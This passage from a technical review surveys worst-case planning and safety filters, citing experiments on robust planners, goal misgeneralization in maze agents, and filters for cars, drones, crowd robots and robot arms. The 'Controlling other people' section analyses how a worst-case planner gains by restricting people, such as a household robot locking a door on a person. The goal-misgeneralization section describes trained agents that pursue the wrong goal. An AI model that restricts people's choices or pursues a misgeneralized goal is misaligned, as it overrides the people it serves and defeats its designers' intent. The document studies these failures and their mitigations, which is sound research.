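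Suppose the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* lists the average gap between the largest and smallest of n draws, which is 3.078 for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. By symmetry, as Cook notes on his mathematics blog, this gap is twice the average of the largest draw, so the smallest averages about −1.54 for 10 draws and −2.51 for 100. A plan with 10 reachable states, all truly worth 5, will score about 3.46 on average. A plan with 100 reachable states, all truly worth 5.5, will average about 2.99. The better plan usually scores lower because the model predicts more states for it.

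The agent then takes the highest of these scores, which pushes the error the other way. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, worked out how the two effects combine. Q-learning is a method in which an agent learns the value of each action from experience, and it tends to overestimate because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Their version keeps N separate estimates for each action, uses the lowest, and then takes the maximum over actions. The arithmetic also fits an agent choosing among equally good plans with N equally good states each. If the errors are uniform between −τ and τ, their formula gives these average errors for a choice among eight options:

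| Estimates per option | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error of the chosen score | +0.78τ | +0.40τ | −0.06τ | −0.44τ |

With four estimates, the two effects nearly cancel. This only partly helps a planner, because its plans will have different numbers of reachable states, so the effects will not cancel equally for all of them.

Low estimates can help or hurt, depending on the problem. In one of Lan and colleagues' tests, an agent could take a guaranteed reward of 0 or enter a region with eight noisy rewards. A method that underestimates settled on a worse policy than ordinary Q-learning when those rewards averaged slightly above 0, but it learned fastest when they averaged slightly below 0. By analogy, a worst-case planner with noisy values will tend to avoid states it has poor estimates of, including good ones.

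*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that the bias shrinks as samples accumulate and the noise falls. Taking four times as many independent measurements of each state would halve the noise and, in the example above, the bias too. Adding back 1.54 or 2.51 would also correct the bias, but only if the states are about equally good. If one state is far worse than the others, it is almost always the minimum, so there is hardly any bias to correct.

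Pearl's more general answer is to estimate the minimum directly. *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions game programs that pass whole probability distributions up the search tree instead of single numbers. If every state's estimate is off by the same amount in the same direction, every plan's score shifts by that amount and the choice of plan stays the same.

### A worst state missing from the model

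A model may omit the true worst state because the modeller left out a disturbance or merged two situations that look alike, such as a sound bridge and a rotten one. The score can then make the plan's worst case look better than it is by any amount, and nothing in the calculation reveals the omission.

Choosing the highest score makes such mistakes matter more. Suppose there are ten plans, each with a pitfall worth 0 and otherwise worth 5, and the modeller overlooks each pitfall with a probability of 10 per cent. Plans with a known pitfall score 0 and plans with an overlooked one score 5. The maxmin rule will pick a plan with an overlooked pitfall whenever there is one, which happens 65 per cent of the time. Someone choosing at random would pick such a plan only 10 per cent of the time. (Nobody in this example has a safe plan, but only the maxmin agent ends up believing that it has one.)

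One possible repair is to add a catch-all state, "something unforeseen happens", worth −10, to every plan, but then all plans tie, as in the meteorite example. Adding the state only to untested plans avoids the tie, but the agent will not try anything new as long as a tested plan scores above −10. The most workable repair seems to be to give the unforeseen a probability, perhaps 0.1 per cent on a familiar route and 2 per cent on a new one, and then average the worst cases, although the probabilities would be guesses and the result would no longer guarantee anything.

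### Controlling other people

Other people's choices count as disturbances, so an agent can shrink its reachable set and raise its score by taking choices away from people. If this argument is right, a worst-case planner has an ongoing reason to restrict everyone around it.

A household robot is carrying hot soup along a corridor. A person behind a door may hold it open for the robot, leading to a state worth 10, or swing it into the robot's path, leading to a state worth 0. The robot can instead lock the door and take a slower route to a state worth 4. Leaving the door alone scores 0 and locking it scores 4, so the robot locks it. A robot that maximized expected value would lock the door only if it put the chance of a collision above 60 per cent. The two rules differ because the minimum ignores any help people might offer.

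The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the worst state must result from the choice that the robot restricts. If the ceiling might fall in and leave a state worth −1 whether or not the door is locked, locking it gains nothing. Second, the robot must be able to restrict people without causing something worse, such as a fight over the key. Third, the state values must not count the restriction as a serious loss. It is hard to make them count it heavily enough to stop the robot locking the door, because a minimum does not add up penalties. The modeller would have to rate the locked door no higher than the collision. If the worst thing a person could do is fatal, being locked in would have to rate as low as death.

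Fixing the list of disturbances in advance does not remove the incentive to lock the door. The person may still push the door, but the push has no effect once it is locked, so the reachable set still shrinks.

Changing what the model assumes about people works better. If the robot has good evidence that this person always looks through the glass before opening the door, it can exclude the collision from the allowed disturbances, and leaving the door alone then scores 10. Putting an upper bound on the probability of a collision is less fragile than excluding it. With a bound of 10 per cent, the lowest expected value of leaving the door alone is 9, against 4 for locking it. Locking scores higher again if the bound rises above 60 per cent, so a robot that knows little about people will still choose to lock them in.

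Another approach is to assume that people follow a rule, such as keeping the door shut while a light is on. However, a guarantee of the form "if people follow the rule, nothing bad happens" also holds when people break the rule, so the robot could satisfy it by provoking them into breaking it. The modeller could instead score every plan against what people could have done if the robot had not changed their options. Locking the door would then not improve a plan's score, but neither would closing a stair gate in front of a toddler, so the modeller would have to list the exceptions.

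When no plan guarantees success, a tie-break can favour plans that leave people free. *Admissibility Over Winning* (2024) proposes that a robot in this position should still try, and should commit to moves that leave another agent able to help it finish. If the soup might spill whatever the robot does, the robot would leave the door unlocked, because the person behind the door might hold it open.

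## Simulation experiments with worst-case planners

The "worst case" in a simulation can be a state, a total or a model. The worst-state score, S_n, takes the worst case only over states. Experimenters have usually taken it over totals or models, so their results are evidence about scores related to S_n and only indirectly about S_n itself.

### Worst totals in early work

In 1994 Matthias Heger adapted Q-learning to the worst case. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value a little towards each new result, so the estimate settles near an average. Heger's version keeps the lowest result instead. With r for the reward and s′ for the next state, each trial changes the estimate to

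Q(s, a) ← min{ Q(s, a), r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b) }.

The estimates can only fall, so they must start at least as high as the true values. They fall towards the lowest discounted total that could follow each action if the agent acts well afterwards. Heger counted costs, so his version has the signs reversed.

A single accident can permanently change the behaviour of Heger's learner. Suppose a robot can walk ten steps along the edge of a cliff, with a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step, or take a detour. A safe walk totals −10, a fall −100 and the detour −30. The walk averages about −19, so an expected-value learner prefers it. Heger's learner prefers it too until the first fall in training. Once that result has propagated back to the start of the path, the estimate there is −100, and no number of safe walks will raise it. Chris Gaskett reported in 2003 that the method was too pessimistic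 in a simulated walk beside a cliff. The learner also has to have an accident before it can avoid one, which matters much more outside a simulator.

Sven Koenig's Min-Max LRTA* (LRTA* stands for "learning real-time A*", a search method) chooses moves by the worst-case number of steps to a goal. His simulated robots had a map of a maze but did not know where they were in it or which way they faced. The robot treats each set of possible positions as one situation and estimates how many steps it still needs from there in the worst case. It looks a little way ahead, picks the move whose worst outcome has the lowest estimate, updates the estimate for its current situation, then moves and looks around.

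The estimates start too low and can only rise, so a robot going in circles keeps raising the estimates along its path until another direction looks better. It will reach the goal as long as every situation it can enter still has a guaranteed way there. A one-way door would break this condition. Moving before the plan is complete saves time because the robot never has to plan for most of the positions it might have been in. But the robots' moves and sensors had no errors, so observations could only narrow the worst case. A robot that slips at random keeps adding new uncertainty as it moves.

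Around 2010, Raphael Fonteneau and colleagues developed a planner that considers the worst case over possible models of the system. It has only a fixed batch of recorded transitions. It assumes that the system is deterministic and that similar states and actions have similar results, with a known limit on how quickly the results can change. Many systems fit the records under these assumptions, so the planner scores a sequence of actions by a lower bound on its total reward that holds for all of them. The bound gets looser the further the planned moves are from any recorded ones.

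One experiment tested the cautious planner on a simulated square containing puddles, with a penalty for crossing them. When the records from inside the puddles were removed, an ordinary learning method planned a route through them, while the cautious planner went around. It avoided the area because it had no data there, not because it had any information about the puddles.

### Minimax regret over a list of models

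Planners that maximize the worst expected value have a reputation for being too cautious. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) tested whether minimizing regret does better. Its planner receives a list of models, any of which could be the true one. It measures a plan's regret in each model by expected cost and looks for the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

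This approach takes the worst case over models and averages over chance within each one. Rigter notes in his doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), that this averaging suits plans that are run many times, because good and bad luck then even out.

To compute regret step by step, the planner first finds the lowest expected cost from every state in every model. It then calculates how much each action adds to that minimum. Suppose the lowest possible cost from the start is 10. The first action costs 3 and leads to a state from which the lowest remaining cost is 9, so it adds 3 + 9 − 10 = 2. The second costs 4 and leads to a state from which the lowest remaining cost is 6, so it adds 4 + 6 − 9 = 1. If the agent then acts optimally, its total cost is 3 + 4 + 6 = 13, which exceeds the lowest possible cost by 3, the sum of the two added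 amounts.

With several models, the planner works backward and at each step assumes the model that maximizes the sum of the loss and the later regret. Rigter and colleagues originally claimed that this gives the exact answer when the uncertainties at different states and actions are independent, but Rigter withdraws the claim in his thesis and calls the method an approximation. The example suggests where it can go wrong, because the 9 is added once and subtracted once, and it cancels only if both come from the same model. If an adversary switches models between the two steps, the losses may no longer add up to the regret in any single model. The adversary can also keep the same model throughout, so the method can overstate a plan's largest regret but cannot understate it.

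Letting the adversary switch models less often can limit the error. The planner chooses what to do for a block of several steps, and one model applies to the whole block. This matters when nearby uncertainties are related. For a glider crossing the sea, for example, the current in one square is a good predictor of the current in the next. Longer blocks take more computing, because the number of states the planner must consider can grow exponentially with block length.

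The experiments covered three tasks:

- **Medical treatment.** A patient's health runs from 0 to 19, and a doctor chooses among three treatments each day for six days. The cost depends on health at the end. There were 250 random problems with 15 models each.
- **Disaster rescue.** A robot crosses a grid to reach a goal. It knows roughly where the swamps and obstacles are but not which squares they occupy. Each problem had 15 models.
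- **Underwater glider.** A glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The 12 models came from real hourly forecasts of the currents for 1 May 2020.

For each problem, Rigter and colleagues found every method's largest regret over the models and divided it by the figure for the worst method, so that 1 is the worst possible score. These are the averages for the regret planner when it does not randomize:

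| Steps per block | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical treatment | 0.596 | 0.538 | 0.497 |
| Disaster rescue | 0.576 | 0.340 | 0.297 |
| Underwater glider | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.504 |

The three-step version had the lowest average in each task among the methods that finished within ten minutes. It beat a planner that minimizes the worst expected cost, a planner that averages the models into one, and an earlier method that compares each action only with the lowest-cost action at that moment. The improvement required more computing time. In the medical task, the average time rose from 5 seconds with one-step blocks to 78 seconds with three-step blocks.

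The closest competing method computes the exact minimax-regret plan among those that always take the same action in the same state. It did well on the two navigation tasks, but the regret planner did better with longer blocks. The regret planner can do better because its actions can also depend on how far it is into a block, which gives it a little memory. The exact method could not solve the medical problems in the time allowed.

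Rigter and colleagues also evaluated the finished plans on 100 new models per problem. The three-step averages on these models were 0.625 for medical treatment, 0.348 for disaster rescue and 0.652 for the glider. The methods were harder to tell apart in the glider task, though longer blocks still tended to do best.

I would be careful about reading these results as evidence against worst-case planning, because the experiments measured regret, which the worst-cost planner was not trying to minimize. To judge what the regret planner gives up, we would also need each plan's highest expected cost over the models. Dividing by the worst method's regret also hides the size of the differences, since a score of 0.5 could mean a regret of 50 instead of 100 or of 0.05 instead of 0.1.

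The worst-state score was no help in choosing a treatment in the medical task. In every model, each treatment has some chance of lowering the patient's health by 3 points in a day, so a patient who starts at 18 or below could reach 0 within six days under any plan. If the state value is the patient's health, all the plans tie, as they did when a meteorite could strike the courier anywhere.

### Choosing the worst prior

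The planners Rigter lists fix their plans in advance and do not try to learn which model is true. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the models and updates it as it acts, but someone has to choose the prior. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues let an adversary choose it and look for the policy that does best against that choice.

They measure expected regret relative to an agent that knows the true model. They don't use worst-case reward because the adversary could pick a world in which every reward is zero, and all policies would tie. Regret avoids this problem because no agent could earn more in such a world.

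In a small example, a prize worth 1 is behind either the left door or the right, and the agent may open one. The worst prior for the agent is 50–50, which gives every policy an expected regret of 0.5. Always opening the left door is therefore optimal for that prior, but it has a regret of 1 if the prize is on the right. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 0.5 wherever the prize is. So an agent can't find the worst prior and then use just any policy that is optimal for it. It may need to mix several such policies.

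For any fixed policy, the worst prior puts all its weight on a single model, so minimizing the worst expected regret over all priors is the same as minimizing the worst regret over models. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that when the list of models is finite and the agent may randomize, the value is the same whether the agent or the adversary moves first.

With a finite list, they can find the worst prior by elimination. They pick a prior near the middle of those still possible and compute the best policy for it. That policy's expected regret changes linearly with the prior, so a flat boundary through the chosen prior separates priors that give the policy higher regret from those that give it lower regret. The worst prior can't be on the lower side, because the best policy there would do at least as well as this one. Discarding that side removes at least a third of the remaining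 volume with high probability, so ten rounds leave less than 2 per cent.

The first experiment used two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The learner had the highest expected regret when its prior gave it no reason to prefer either machine. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior was close to uniform but put slightly more weight on machines that nearly always or nearly never pay. The worst prior changed with the discount factor and the number of machines, so no single prior is worst for every problem.

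Another experiment compared the minimax policy with the best policy for a uniform prior on five generated sets of 16 models. The agent had only five steps, which made exact calculation possible. The minimax policy had a significantly lower worst-case expected regret. An exact minimax policy has the lowest worst-case regret by definition, so the comparison is useful mainly for showing that the gap between the two policies is significant.

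A harder test used problems with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, in which the transition probabilities could take any values. The set of possible models is then infinite, so the elimination method no longer works. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead alternated between small changes to the policy that lowered its regret and small changes to the prior that raised that regret. They then compared the minimax policy with a policy trained for the uniform prior and one trained for the worst prior they had found, evaluating all three under six priors.

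The minimax policy was the most robust across all six priors taken together. However, four of the six were the uniform prior, the worst prior found and two blends of them. The other two were a prior spread over deterministic models and a single standard test problem. These six cover a narrow range of mistakes, and the training method is not guaranteed to find the true minimax policy in problems of this kind. The result supports hedging against a wrong prior in very small problems, but it does not show how a learner would perform if its prior excluded the true model.

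### Training an agent that may learn the wrong goal

A trained agent can be competent in new situations and still pursue the wrong goal there, a failure called goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner. When the cheese is later somewhere else, the mouse still runs efficiently to that corner.

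Each maze layout is called a "level" and serves as a model here. A level distinguishes the two goals if some policy that is ideal for reaching the corner does badly at reaching the cheese. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share after training, and let C measure how badly such a policy can do in those levels. Returns run from 0 to 1. Training is never perfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what can happen if it ends within ε of the best achievable result.

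Their theorem about expected value shows that if α is at most ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the corner perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short on the cheese. The proof uses a policy that pursues the corner everywhere. It loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α and ε both at 0.01, the mouse passes. If every later level is distinguishing and C is 0.8, it loses more than 0.8 on average. The theorem shows only that such a policy is acceptable, not that training will find it.

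They prove that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum has a regret of at most ε after deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within 0.01 of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, including the rare ones. If the agent can't see which level it is in, the bound is weaker, because even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret.

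The two theorems use the same ε, but coming within 0.01 of the best result in every level is much harder than doing so on average. The regret result therefore describes what successful training would guarantee, and the experiments are needed to find out whether training succeeds.

Maximizing the worst expected value would not give the same protection. If the cheese in one maze is completely walled off, every policy earns 0 there, so all policies have the same worst case and the mouse that runs to the corner scores as well as any other. Its regret in that maze is also 0, so a regret-based trainer focuses instead on mazes where the mouse could have done better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show more generally that the worst-value objective can allow goal misgeneralization when the best achievable return in some levels is low.

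The experiments used agents trained in three simulated grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the wrong goal the mouse could learn was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted time.

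The standard method, domain randomization, trains on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. The regret-based methods store levels in which the agent seems to be doing much worse than it could, and train on those. Robust prioritized level replay can store only levels drawn from the original distribution, while ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and measured the average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

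Agents trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless at least about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods produced agents that learned the right goal in the corner task at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares. These methods usually trained agents on distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original distribution, as the theory predicts.

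The methods had to estimate regret, and the quality of the estimate made a large difference. The practical estimator treats the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best possible return. The other estimator solves each maze exactly with a graph algorithm, which is possible here only because the mazes are simple. With exact solutions, ACCEL was very robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

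With the practical estimator, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the key task. A level with only three chests rarely gives a high return by chance, so the agent's best past result there can be far below what is possible. The estimated regret is too low as a result, and the trainer passes over the levels the agent most needs. For example, if an agent has always scored 0.2 where 0.9 is possible, its estimated regret is 0, though its true regret is 0.7. ACCEL's generation of new levels seems to have made this worse by giving the trainer more ways to follow a misleading estimate.

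Every regret-based method also has trouble when distinguishing levels are rare enough. Level replay can't repeat a maze it has never drawn, and in the main experiments ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such changes, ACCEL could learn the right goal even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution. The trainer still needs a reward that is correct in distinguishing levels. If the designers had accidentally rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner in those levels, minimizing regret would have taught it to ignore the cheese.

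## Tests on vehicles and robots

Engineers usually build a worst-state score into a safety filter and rarely use the score alone to control a machine. The filter is a program that sits between the machine and another controller, which may be a human driver. The controller proposes an action, and the filter changes it only if the predicted worst-state score would fall too low.

### How a safety filter works

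The filter that Sahin and colleagues built for a car uses the value V from the backward recursion. For the car, V is the distance from the edge of the track that it can guarantee for the next 12 seconds. The filter predicts where an action would take the car after a short time Δt and accepts the action if

V(next state) ≥ max{ (1 − 3Δt) × V(current state), 0 }.

The guaranteed margin must stay at zero or above, and it may shrink only gradually. If Δt were 0.05 seconds, a car with a margin of 2 metres could lose up to 30 centimetres of it in one step, and a car with a margin of 20 centimetres could lose up to 3. The filter therefore leaves the driver fairly free in the middle of the track and much less free near the edge. At each step it tests 129 candidate actions, including the proposed one, and applies the acceptable action closest to the proposal. If none is acceptable, a recovery policy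 trained along with V takes over.

This division of work avoids some of the maxmin rule's inaction. The maxmin courier waits at the depot because waiting scores 5 and the road only 4, however well the road might turn out. A filter with a floor of 4 blocks the bridge but permits both the road and waiting, so a courier who wants the highest expected value can take the road. The other controller also breaks ties between safe plans, so they no longer matter. The problem of inaction returns only if every useful action scores below the floor.

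Without a safe set at the end of the 12 seconds, a positive V now does not guarantee a positive V at the next step. This is probably harmless for a car that can stop in a few seconds, but it would matter more for a machine that cannot stop.

### A full-scale car near the limit of grip

Sahin and colleagues describe the car by eight numbers: its position along the track, sideways offset, heading, speed, rate of turn, sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it is going), steering angle and driving or braking force. The model also includes an adversary that can twist the car and push it sideways. At the half-strength setting used in most of the simulations, the push could move a car travelling at 13 metres per second sideways at up to 2.1 metres per second.

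The team trained a neural network on the recursion, in 24 blocks of half a second. The network also receives the shape of the next 254 metres of track, the strength of the adversary and the friction coefficient between tyres and road. One network can therefore serve many tracks and surfaces.

In simulation, they trained the filter on 27 racing circuits and tested it on 11 track shapes it had not seen. They deliberately tuned the proposing controller to drive too fast, and without a filter it left the track in every run. These are the results at a grip of 0.92, the figure for the real test site:

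| Filter | Runs that left the track | Steps changed | Mean speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | – | – |
| Trained on other tracks | 0% | 74.2% | 13.07 m/s |
| Retrained for each test track | 0% | 74.1% | 13.16 m/s |

The filter trained on other tracks also kept the car on course on all 11 unseen tracks at every grip from 0.4 to 2.0, with mean speeds from 5.32 to 18.91 metres per second. A filter trained only for a grip of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6, and in 43 to 53 per cent of runs at 1.2 and above. The team ran 30 trials at each grip, so the true failure rate could be nearly 10 per cent even where no trial failed.

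In those runs the filter was given the true grip. The team then gave it wrong values, again in simulation. Errors of up to about 0.10 did no harm. At a true grip of 0.92, the car left the track in 43 per cent of runs when the filter's value was 0.20 too high and in 40 per cent when it was 0.20 too low. With an error of 0.30 in either direction, about 90 per cent of runs failed.

A filter that overestimates grip also overestimates the car's safety margin, so it intervenes too little. Underestimating grip also causes failures, because a steering command that suits a slippery road can take a car with good grip off the track. The lowest grip is therefore not always the worst case, even though assuming it seems cautious. On a slippery surface, overestimating grip was still the worse mistake. At a true grip of 0.72, assuming 0.92 caused failures in 73 per cent of runs, and assuming 0.52 caused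 them in 17 per cent.

The team also tried a filter that takes the lowest V over all grips within 10 per cent of the assumed one. It had no failures either, and was slightly slower on the unseen tracks at 0.92 (12.66 metres per second). The lowest V can still be too optimistic if the grip is uncertain, because each V is based on the best driving for its own grip, but a driver who doesn't know the grip must choose one action for the whole range.

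The hardware tests used a full-size electric passenger car on a closed, dry test area. A professional driver tried to steer it out of a corridor 6.8 metres wide, and in every session the filter kept the car's centre of gravity inside. The top speed was 20.8 metres per second (75 kilometres per hour), and the 99th-percentile acceleration was 0.99 g. The filter changed the driver's command 84 per cent of the time while the car was moving. It intervened almost constantly when V was near zero and 15 per cent of the time when V was highest. When it intervened near the edge, it usually steered the opposite way from the driver.

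The team also set the filter's assumed grip to 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00 on the real car, when the actual grip was 0.92, and the car stayed in the corridor each time. In simulation, the first failures came at assumed grips of 0.72 and 1.12. The team did not try those values on the real car, so its tests there confirm that the filter tolerates small errors but do not show how large an error it can tolerate.

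An autonomous racing controller then drove ten timed laps with each filter on an oval, and some of the filters also ran on a bean-shaped track:

| Filter trained on | Oval, mean lap | Bean, mean lap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test site's tracks | 18.43 s | 22.38 s |
| Other tracks only | 18.08 s | 22.30 s |
| Other tracks, then adjusted with data from the site | 17.85 s | – |

The oval times differ by 3.1 per cent, so a filter with no prior exposure to the track added little or no lap time compared with one with prior exposure. These times do not show how much filtering itself slows a lap, because there are no unfiltered laps for comparison.

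Sahin and colleagues warn that their learned V is an "uncertified certificate", because a network only approximates the recursion. Their car model's predicted accelerations also differed from the measured ones by up to 3.22 metres per second squared. The car still stayed in the corridor, but the team tested it on only two track shapes, on dry ground. V also doesn't cover rollover or tyre wear.

Researchers can also use the score to train a controller. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a steering policy to avoid an obstacle on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3. They penalized it for entering states from which a learned reachability value predicted a collision or loss of stability. In simulation, it avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane in all ten runs. A policy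 penalized only for current danger also avoided every collision, but completed the manoeuvre in 70 per cent of runs. On a real car at about 15 metres per second, the first policy left more room around the obstacle than a conventional planner did. No filter checks the policy while it drives, so nothing would correct a mistake it learned in training.

### Wind stronger than the filter expects

A filter's guarantee covers only the disturbances its designers allowed for. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) tested filters on disturbances beyond these, using a simulated drone flying between tall buildings, where the wind strengthens towards the street. They ran each filter 50 times with ten goals per run. The last column gives the average of the drone's closest distances to its goals, in the simulation's units.

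| What the filter assumes | How it gets V | Runs with a safety violation | Distance to goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The wind stays as it is now | Grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| The wind stays as it is now | Neural network | 90% | 1.19 |
| The strongest wind is everywhere | Grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| The wind keeps rising as it is now | Grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| The wind keeps rising as it is now | Neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

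A filter that assumes steady wind underestimates the wind the drone will encounter at lower altitudes. The filter that allows for the strongest wind everywhere never failed, but inaction became a problem again. The drone often never left its starting area because almost every useful action scored below the minimum allowed.

Tonkens and colleagues' own method measures the wind and assumes that it will keep rising at the measured rate until it reaches the known maximum. The drone must always be able to reach a safe set, such as the open sky above the buildings, before the wind reaches that maximum. For example, if the maximum is 2, the current wind is 0.5 and the wind is rising by 0.3 per second, the drone has (2 − 0.5)/0.3 = 5 seconds to reach the safe set. The drone can therefore fly down between the buildings as long as it can still get out in time.

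The two versions of this method follow the same rule, but the one with a neural network failed far more often. Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of the difference to errors in the learned values, and many of the neural network version's violations happened outside the windy areas. This suggests that an uncertified score can miss many violations.

The researchers also flew small real drones among stacked boxes. Because these drones are very sensitive to uneven gusts, the researchers added false disturbances to the position readings instead of using wind. The drone crashed in 4 of 5 flights with a learned filter based on the assumption that disturbances are steady, and in none of 5 with the new filter. Five flights per filter is a small sample.

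### Robots that freeze in crowds

People's movements are harder to bound than wind. If a robot knows only that a pedestrian walks at up to 1.4 metres per second, it must assume that someone in the middle of a corridor 6 metres wide could reach either wall in just over two seconds. Any path that passes the person later than this includes a possible collision, so a robot that plans for the worst case has to stop. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied this "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

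The usual explanation for why robots freeze in crowds is that the predicted positions of pedestrians spread out until they block every path. Trautman and Krause argued that freezing has little to do with how individual people are predicted or how uncertain those predictions are. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) accepts spreading predictions as one cause, but explains why perfect predictions would not be enough to prevent freezing. If five people walk abreast towards the robot and fill the corridor, the robot finds no gap even if it knows their exact paths. Real people would move aside as the robot approached, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot take that into account.

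The remedy is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, start with a separate probability for each person's path, based on their movements so far and where they may be going. They multiply these together, and then multiply by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment, counting the robot as a walker:

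1 − α exp(−x / 2h²),

where x is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. The factor is close to 1 when two walkers are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they would be in the same place. Sets of paths with collisions therefore become improbable, and those in which everyone gives way a little become more probable. The robot finds the most probable set, takes the next step of its own path, observes the crowd and repeats the calculation.

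This planner now assumes the most probable outcome, in which people make room for the robot, rather than the worst one. If someone doesn't make room, the robot must detect this in time and replan.

Trautman and colleagues tested the method with a real robot in a university cafeteria. The robot had to cross 6 metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain at lunchtime, with 5 to 30 people around. Overhead cameras tracked them, and the robot received the five tracks most likely to lead to a collision. The team attempted about 800 runs over roughly three months and completed 488.

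The new planner did about as well as a human operator steering by remote control when there was nearly one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the new planner, and more than twice as often as a simpler cooperative planner that assumed a single known goal for each person. A reactive planner, which responds to obstacles as they come near, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. Leaving cooperation out of the model therefore made the robot less safe as well as less useful, although the planner that left it out was not a strict worst-case planner.

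People make room for a robot only if they notice it. In crowds of more than 0.3 people per square metre, diners barely saw the first version, so Trautman and colleagues enlarged it to the size of a human torso and gave it a head and a sun hat. They think the crowd was probably also affected by an operator who walked within a few metres of the robot in case of emergency, and people may have made some of the room for the operator.

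Later planners of this kind have matched human walkers in tests on recorded crowds, but people in a recording can't react to the robot, so those tests provide little evidence about cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) instead works out the area where the robot might freeze or get in people's way and steers the robot around it. This makes freezing less common, but according to the paper, a robot cannot avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate.

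### When the robot only estimates its state

A filter can also fail because the robot's estimate of its position is wrong. Paudel and Borquez measured how often this leads to collisions, but only in simulation. The tasks were evading a pursuer that always made its most dangerous turn, flying a drone past an obstacle, and driving a car past an obstacle while the car's position readings got worse. They compared an ordinary filter, an ordinary filter with a large fixed safety margin, and their own filter, which predicts how the uncertainty will change. The percentages are collision rates, and the ranges for the pursuit cover three levels of initial uncertainty.

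| Filter | Pursuit | Drone | Car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25–31% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Treats the estimate as exact | 24–30% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Adds a large fixed margin | 4–7% | 0% | 0% |
| Predicts the uncertainty | 0.1–2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary filter acted too late. In the drone task, it first intervened 0.78 metres from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres, while the filter that predicts uncertainty intervened at 1.41 metres. A large fixed margin also prevented collisions in the drone and car tasks, but it made the filter intervene more than necessary when the estimate was good. In the car task, the filter with the fixed margin acted in 49 per cent of time steps, compared with 29 per cent for the one that predicts uncertainty. In the pursuit, corrections to the estimate gradually used up the fixed margin because its designers had not allowed for them.

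A drawback of the new filter is that it intervenes often. In the pursuit it did so in 91 to 100 per cent of runs, partly because Paudel and Borquez chose very noisy sensors to make the effect visible. Its safety also depends on how many standard deviations of error it allows for. The table gives the drone results for three standard deviations, with no collisions in 2,000 runs. With two, the drone collided in 1.55 per cent of runs.

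### Moving a filter to another robot

The same hand movement can be safe for one robot arm but make another arm's elbow hit something. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested whether a learned filter can allow for this on a robot it has never controlled. They simulated five two-armed robots doing household tasks such as stacking bowls, with a drinks carton in the way. The proposing controller planned as if the carton were not there. They trained the filter on four robots and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each robot had been left out of training once.

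Without a filter, 64.1 per cent of runs ended in a collision with the carton. The filter lowered this to 39.8 per cent on robots it was trained on and to 49.8 per cent on new ones. It helped on a new robot with seven joints per arm, though it was trained only on robots with six. But on one new robot, Piper, collisions rose from 51.6 to 56.0 per cent, so a filter can make an unfamiliar robot less safe.

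Training on several robots seems to help a little. Filters trained on a single robot had a collision rate of 54.4 per cent on new robots, but results varied by about 8 points from filter to filter, so the apparent benefit could be due to chance. Tabbara and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and have not yet tried the filter on hardware.

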